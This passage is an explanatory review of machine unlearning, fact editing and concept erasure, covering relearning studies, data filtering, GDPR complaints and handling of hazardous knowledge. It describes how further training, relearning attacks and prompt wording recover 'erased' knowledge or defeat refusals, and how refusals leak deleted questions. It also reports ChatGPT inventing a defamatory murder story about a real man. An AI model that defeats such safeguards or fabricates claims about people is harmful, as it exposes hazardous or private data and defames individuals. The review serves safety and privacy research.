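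A model with no knowledge still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so complete removal would not bring the recovery rate to zero. If the original model scores 80%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31% (25% divided by 80%), and a rate of 88% would correspond to an accuracy of about 70%.

For the random birthdays, the recovery rate was again high with RMU but below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining on T. That is slightly above guessing, perhaps because Deeb and Roger reported the best result from several settings. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about a third, so after retraining, the models unlearned with these two methods were hardly more accurate than the one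 that had never learned the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts added that way easier to reverse. Rupa and Andy's probe failed on a fine-tuned secret, which also suggests that recent additions leave different traces from older knowledge. Both are reasons not to rely on test sets such as TOFU, which measure how well a method removes invented facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. The woman's address, by contrast, entered the model during its original training.

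Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model random birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98% correctly. They then trained only the second half to withhold some birthdays and keep others, so the layers that had learned the birthdays stayed unchanged. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. They acknowledge that a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might still defeat the test.

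### Recovery from unrelated training

Old knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two-layer networks simple enough to see what the weights encode. Each network learned a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)", which is true if every variable in at least one bracket is true. Each bracket, or clause, stands for one piece of knowledge.

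They removed one clause by gradient ascent, task-vector negation, or distilling a student on data that leaves out the clause. They then trained the networks further and counted the clause as recovered when a network detected at least 80% of its true cases. The table shows how many runs recovered the clause within 60 passes through the data, with the median number of passes in brackets.

| Further training data | Gradient ascent | Task-vector negation | Distillation |
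|---|---|---|---|
| Only the removed clause | 100% (7) | 100% (10) | 100% (17) |
| All clauses | 100% (9) | 100% (10) | 0% |
| Only the other clauses | 46% (37) | 83% (14) | 0% |

The last row shows that training on unrelated clauses often restored the removed one. The measure counts only correct detections, so a network that had just become more likely to output "yes" would also score well. This bias probably doesn't fully explain the recovery, because the distilled networks never recovered under the same training.

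The directions of the weights may explain this. After gradient ascent and task-vector negation, the weights for the removed clause pointed in almost exactly the same direction as in the original network, whereas the distilled network's weights were unrelated to the original ones. Kodama and colleagues also found that further training moved the weights along nearly the same line as the removal had, which they interpret as a tendency to restore the original encoding.

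However, their measure ignores whether the weights move forwards or backwards along the line. The variables in a clause also play identical roles, so their weights may tend to rise and fall together under any training. This would produce movement along one line even without a tendency to return, and the clauses that were never removed showed nearly the same pattern. The clause's recovery is stronger evidence than the direction of the weights.

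Different starting weights may explain why the distillation result seems to conflict with Rupa and Andy's. Their distilled student started from the weights of the model that had memorised the secrets, and it still carried a trace of them. Kodama and colleagues' student had unrelated weights, which suggests that it was trained from scratch. Training a model to imitate a clean teacher changes the model's answers but may leave much of what produced the earlier ones in its weights. A new network has no such weights, although it can still learn anything that the teacher's predictions reveal.

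### Image generators

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, examined two methods for erasing concepts from image generators, Unified Concept Editing and Erased Stable Diffusion. They found that light further training often brought the concepts back with substantial visual fidelity, and they concluded that the methods suppress concepts without eliminating them.

One paper counts a concept as removed only if no small adjustment to the weights and prompt makes the model draw it again. But a small adjustment can also teach a model a concept it never knew. One of the paper's two tests trains the erased model on a handful of pictures of the erased concept using DreamBooth, a technique normally used to teach an image generator a new subject, such as the user's own dog. A model that never knew the concept might learn it from those pictures too, so the erased model's ability to draw it after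 this training does not establish that it remembered the concept.

Their other test reverses the training behind Erased Stable Diffusion and needs no new pictures. It uses a model's own predictions to strengthen a concept such as "church" relative to the more general "building". Their formula does not make clear whether those predictions come from the erased model, in which case the test amplifies something that was still there, or from the original, in which case it may be copying the concept back.

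Image generators may also lose concepts in more than one way. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that steer the model away from a concept from methods that destroy the model's ability to generate it, so a single conclusion may not hold for all erasure methods.

### Models that never learned the topic

Deeb and Roger point out that the speed of relearning means little without a baseline, because even a model that never had the knowledge eventually learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides one. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models saw all the data, and others saw data with a sensitive area of biology filtered out. The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions.

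The filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list. Its strongest form removes every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In a weaker form, a small classifier checks the documents flagged in the final phase and keeps the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

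O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on text about the missing topic. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. If an unlearned model recovers that quickly while a model that never learned the topic does not, the unlearned model must have kept something that helps it relearn.

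They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did no better on the biology questions, but circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's vectors on an unwanted topic, soon stopped working. Similarly, Kodama and colleagues found that unrelated training restored a suppressed clause in their small networks but could not restore one that a fresh student had never learned.

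Filtering the training data does not guarantee that a model lacks the knowledge. A list of terms will miss some documents, and a model may infer part of what is missing from related biology that remains in the data. The filtered models could also answer questions when given a relevant passage in the prompt, so removing knowledge from the weights does not stop a model from using a source. Circuit breaking helped block this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a relevant passage together.

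A model can also score well on multiple-choice tests without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the WMDP questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model assesses each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at the level of guessing on this second test. An attack that altered the models' internal vectors raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the second test, so it may have improved test-taking without recovering any biology knowledge.

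The same weakness could inflate recovery rates measured on WMDP, because retraining on T might teach a model to exploit the form of the questions. It is less likely to explain Deeb and Roger's results on historical years, where the options should all be about the same length.

O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching the filtered models false facts about the topic would protect them further. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite documents on the missing topic in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the text radically and filled it with school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten documents into the final phase of training.

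The false documents seemed to slow later relearning slightly, but they had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. Adding false information to a model that already lacks the knowledge can therefore be worse than adding nothing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test. They also think that rewriting each document separately did not teach the models a consistent set of false facts.

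Distillation on filtered data, in which a new model learns from an existing one but only on approved text, may be an alternative to training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and co-workers that tested models with up to 500 million weights and up to 500 steps of relearning. Those limits are well below the scale of the filtering experiments, so it is uncertain whether the approach would work as well in larger models.

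### When recovery fails

A successful recovery of independent facts gives a minimum for what the weights contain. Suppose each question has n equally likely answers and a retrained model gets a share a of them right. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, then implies that the model's answers carry at least

log₂ n − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂(n − 1)

bits per fact, where H(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a. With four options and 90% accuracy, the minimum is about 1.4 of the 2 possible bits. With 25% accuracy, the minimum is zero. A failed attempt therefore sets no useful limit, because every model contains at least zero bits.

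Whether an attempt to recover erased knowledge fails also depends on how thorough it is. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's vectors to make fine-tuning less effective. They restored accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model, after trying many more learning rates and lengths of training than usual. EMBER's good results after relearning likewise apply only to the training its developers tried. A method such as PARS, which trains against one kind of decoder, needs testing with other kinds.

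A failed recovery is more convincing evidence of erasure if the same test has found facts that the researchers knew were hidden, and if a model that never learned the facts gives a similar result. Deeb and Roger had both kinds of evidence for the random birthdays. Even so, the two methods that did well on the birthdays probably left information behind. Training on wrong answers uses every option except the true one, so the omission reveals the answer. Gradient difference can leave the true answer with a conspicuously low probability. Retraining on T did not exploit either clue, but another test might.

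## When to replace a fact and when to remove it

Removing a fact is hard, and proving its removal is harder, so a developer should first work out whether a complaint calls for removal at all. Three questions settle most cases:

1. Is there a correct new value that the model ought to give?
2. Does the harm come from the model stating the old value, or from anyone being able to obtain it?
3. Who has the weights?

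Replacing a fact requires a correct new value, because an edit changes (s, r, o) to (s, r, o*). Without a correct o*, the developer can only install a false value or a refusal. The new value must also be one the model should disclose. If a woman moves house and doesn't want a chatbot to give out her address, replacing the old address with the new one doesn't solve the problem.

The second question decides which requirement applies. If only the statement does harm, f(x) = o* is enough, and traces of the old value in the weights don't matter. If the harm lies in anyone obtaining the old value, the developer has to consider every possible reader, and what those readers can see depends on who has the weights. While the developer keeps them, outsiders only get text, although they can still reword their questions or paste in a trained prefix. Once the weights are public, anyone can probe them,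 train them further or undo an edit. The developer can't take them back either, a point that noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) makes about Meta's Llama models. (noyb is a privacy campaign group based in Vienna.)

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of unlearning. Behavioural suppression stops the output, representation-level attenuation weakens the internal representations behind it, and true forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. They consider suppression enough for copyrighted text, but call for attenuation for memorised personal information and true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. No method they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting.

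Setting one fixed level of protection for each kind of information doesn't account for who has the model's weights. Shankar and colleagues pair personal information with an attacker who has only partial knowledge of the model. Anyone who downloads an open model has all of its weights, so a person's address stored in them probably needs as much protection as hazardous knowledge does.

| Case | Correct new value to give? | Where the harm lies | First choice |
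|---|---|---|---|
| An officeholder has changed | Yes | In the statement | Edit, whoever has the weights |
| A false statement about a person | Sometimes | Mostly in the statement | Edit if there is a correct value, otherwise a refusal |
| A private address | No | In anyone obtaining it | Removal, before any release of the weights |
| Hazardous knowledge | No | In anyone obtaining it | Refusal if the weights stay private, filtered training data if not |
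| A protected attribute in a classifier | No | In a predictor using it | Concept erasure |

### An officeholder has changed

The change of prime minister calls for an edit. Andy Burnham is the correct new value, and it harms nobody if the weights still link Keir Starmer to the office.

The main cost of an edit is inconsistency. After changing (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer), the developer has at least four other kinds of question to check:

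- "What office does Andy Burnham hold?" has Burnham as its subject, so ROME would use a different key and need a separate edit.
- "Where was the British prime minister born?" requires the model to find the officeholder first and his birthplace second. The model may do this with the new name, or it may have learned the old answer as a fact in its own right.
- "What is Keir Starmer's job?" should now get a different answer, although the edit didn't mention him as a subject.
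- "Who was prime minister in March 2026?" should get the same answer as before.

Only some consequences of a changed fact can be deduced from its new value. If Burnham appoints a new chancellor, the edited triple doesn't contain the new chancellor's name, so the developer has to look it up and make another edit.

Editing a fact can change a model's related answers too little or too much. For example, an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine also led the model to credit him with the first vaccine. Small failure rates also compound. If five answers depended on the edited fact and each independently had a 90% chance of being right, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

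A developer would therefore do better to list the dependent facts, edit them together, and test the model's free-form answers, including its answers to questions about the past. This is a lot of work for one office, and a model holds facts about thousands of them. Editing makes most sense as a stopgap for a few important changes until the next model is ready.

### A false statement about a person

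European law gives people one right that is close to editing a fact and another that is close to removing it. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority, lists both among the rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 16, the right to rectification, lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. Article 17, the right to erasure, lets them have their data deleted on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing.

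Two complaints by noyb test how these rights apply to ChatGPT. In the first, from April 2024, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct or erase a wrong date of birth. Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts. But in Fortune's summary of the complaint, OpenAI said it was impossible to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date. Both versions come from noyb's side of the dispute.

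This case calls for an edit under the three questions, because a correct date exists, the harm comes from the statement, and OpenAI keeps the weights. Researchers had been making such edits to open models since 2022. But Yang and colleagues found that these edits often fail on ordinary questions, so they are a poor basis for promising anyone an accurate answer.

The second complaint is harder to classify. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It falsely described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The invented story correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. In a complaint to the Norwegian authority in March 2025, noyb (2025) argued that this violated Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete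 the defamatory output and fine-tune the model.

There may be no stored fact to delete in this case. Shankar and colleagues point out that invented claims come from entangled associations in the weights, not from a particular training example, so unlearning methods are poorly suited to them. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports noyb's view that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could search the web, but that the false information remains in the system. If the model made up the story as it wrote, it retains a tendency to produce such stories, which a developer can't remove the way they would remove a memorised sentence.

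An edit could make the model say that Holmen has never been convicted of murder. That statement would be true, but it would also tie his name to murder, and a reader might wonder why the subject came up. For a private person about whom the model knows little, "I don't know" is probably the best answer. If the true details about his family came from the training data, they need the same treatment as a private address.

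Neither complaint has led to a decision, according to noyb's published records. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the date-of-birth case. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed that case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's page tracking it, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending late that year. The Norwegian case also went to the Irish authority, which is the lead authority for OpenAI. noyb's annual report describes the Norwegian case as pending, and the latest entry on noyb's page for it is an update from the Irish authority on 30 June 2025.

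Data protection authorities have said more about models in general. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) after the Irish authority asked for a common view, noting that the national authorities had no harmonised position. According to the Board, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never designed the model to reveal them. This includes inaccurate data that the model infers statistically, so a company can't avoid the law merely by showing that the data were inferred.

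The Board treats a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and how the developer releases the model.

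In erasure terms, this is guardedness against readers with reasonable resources. It is weaker than the mutual-information standard, because a model could pass while its weights still held information too hard for those readers to extract. A model that passes today could fail later, when extraction becomes easier.

The opinion does not say how a developer should handle a single person's request. It lists possible safeguards, including unlearning, output filters and techniques "that attempt to remove or suppress personal data". These help a company argue that its interests outweigh the risks to individuals, but the Board does not say that any of them satisfies Article 17. If a company has broken the law, an authority may order it to erase part of a dataset. Where that is impossible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if the measure is proportionate.

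CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* holds that people's rights cover any model that is not anonymous, but calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions". According to the trade publication PPC Land, a company can retrain its model periodically to handle many requests at once, but must use robust output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. CNIL is therefore prepared to accept suppression in some cases, and noyb's complaints will test whether the Irish authority is too.

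### A private address

An edit doesn't help here, because the true address does harm as soon as anyone obtains it and may survive elsewhere in the model. If the invented replacement happens to exist, strangers may turn up at somebody else's door. If it doesn't exist, the model still gives a false answer about a named person, which probably conflicts with the same accuracy principle noyb relies on.

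A developer who keeps the weights private should combine unlearning with a filter. Unlearning reduces how much information a reworded question can draw out, and the filter catches some of what remains. The developer should also test with indirect questions, since answers that give a postcode and the name of a school may narrow the address down to a few streets.

If the developer plans to release the weights, the address has to be removed first, because a filter on a website doesn't apply to copies of the model that other people run. The safest way is to delete the page from the training data before training. If the model is already trained, the developer can either use an unlearning method, which may leave the address recoverable, or pay to train the model again.

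After a release, the developer can only publish a corrected version and ask people to use it. The Board notes in its opinion that Article 19 of the GDPR may require a model's developer to tell companies that use the model about an erasure. PPC Land reports that CNIL expects companies to supply updated versions and suggests contracts that allow only those versions to be used. These measures don't stop someone who has copied the old weights from keeping them.

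### Hazardous technical knowledge

Some knowledge could help people make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. It has no correct new value, and the harm comes from anyone obtaining it. A developer can train the model to refuse requests for it, try to remove it, or teach the model false facts in its place.

Refusal leaves the knowledge in the model. This can help a developer who keeps the weights private, because they can offer vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version that answers. But Shankar and colleagues note that carefully worded prompts alone can extract such knowledge. If the weights are public, refusal offers little protection, because further training can undo it.

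Removal, if it worked, would also protect a released model. The best evidence is for filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but this has to be done before training. A developer with a finished model has to rely on unlearning, and with most of the methods tested so far, much of the knowledge returns after further training.

The main drawback of removal is that it can also damage useful related knowledge. Dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary medicine, and people who defend a network need to know how others attack one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed whole topics from Gemma, every method they tried also lowered accuracy on related topics.

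Teaching false facts is the worst of the three options. O'Brien and colleagues tried it and found no clear benefit, and it can mislead legitimate users without stopping attackers. A laboratory technician who asks how to store a dangerous substance may trust the false answer and have an accident, while an attacker with enough time can check it against other sources.

A developer who keeps the weights private can reasonably train the model to refuse harmful requests, backed by filters and monitoring, so that the knowledge stays available for legitimate work. If the developer plans to publish the weights, they should filter the knowledge out of the training data. Once a model has learned it, the only dependable protection at present is not to publish the weights.

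### A protected attribute in a classifier

Suppose an employer uses a language model to turn job applications into vectors and trains a linear classifier on them to pick candidates for interview. The employer doesn't want the classifier to use gender. Editing a fact can't achieve this, because the information about each applicant's gender is already correct and needs to be made unavailable to the classifier. Concept erasure is designed for this situation, where the concept varies across thousands of applicants.

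After LEACE, the mean vector is the same for men and women, so a linear classifier gives both groups the same average score, whatever weights it learns. But the employer makes decisions with a threshold, and equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose four women each score 1, and four men score 0, 0, 0 and 4. Both averages are 1, yet a threshold of 2 selects one man and no women, so the employer also has to check the selection rates.

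The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers or people who already know another label, such as an applicant's profession. An employer can erase gender from the vectors before sharing them with another company, but if it shares the whole model, the recipient can leave the eraser out.

### Refusals that reveal the question

Removal can also leave a visible gap. If a medical chatbot answers ordinary questions about a patient but refuses questions about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that there was something to hide.

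Au, Kurmanji and colleagues reported in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (September 2026) that refusals can reveal which questions a developer has deleted. They tested three unlearning methods that lead models to refuse, using benchmark data and open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the developer had deleted information about a single subject, an outsider who saw only the models' written answers could identify that subject every time and reconstruct most of the deleted questions.

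Hiding the deleted answers more thoroughly did not stop the outsider from reconstructing the questions. In one setting, the outsider reconstructed 96% of the questions even though the model's replies shared no words with the deleted answers. That model would have received a perfect score on a common unlearning test that measures only this word overlap.

The risk may be smaller for a commercial chatbot. The outsider in these tests knew many of the questions that the developer had kept, and had to search at most a few hundred names. Depending on the unlearning method, between a fifth and almost half of the reconstructed questions were wrong, even though a question counted as correct as long as it matched a deleted one in topic. But someone who already suspects that facts about a particular person were deleted doesn't need to search through names.

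How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the model refuses in other cases. Suppose one person in 1,000 has asked for deletion, and the model always refuses to discuss those people but also refuses for 1% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the probability that a given person asked for deletion from 0.1% to

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9.1%

If the model refuses to give any private person's home address, an outsider learns nothing from a refusal, and the probability stays at 0.1%. This is a good reason to follow CNIL's advice, as reported by PPC Land, to prefer general rules against generating personal data over lists of blocked names. However, the model then also refuses some harmless requests, such as when a person asks for their own address.

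A developer could avoid the refusal by letting the model guess. A guess about an unknown date may do no harm, but one about a person could produce another story like the one about Holmen, so a general refusal is usually better there.

### Editing and erasure as experiments

Researchers also use both operations to study how models work. They edit a fact to test whether a particular part of the model controls an answer, and they erase a concept to test whether the model uses it at all.

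If rewriting one matrix changes a model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, that matrix can determine the answer. The edit is only weak evidence that the matrix stored the original fact, because a strong new signal can override an old one from elsewhere in the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that causal tracing was little help in predicting which layer would be best to edit.

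If a probe can read the continent from the vectors for landmarks, a researcher can use amnesic probing to erase that information and test whether the model needs it to find the city. She should also test the effect of removing the same number of random directions, to check whether any loss comes from the missing concept or from general damage.

If accuracy falls only when she erases the continent, the model was relying on it. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the linear signal that the eraser removed at that layer. It could still be using the continent in a nonlinear form, or later layers could be recomputing it from other words in the prompt.
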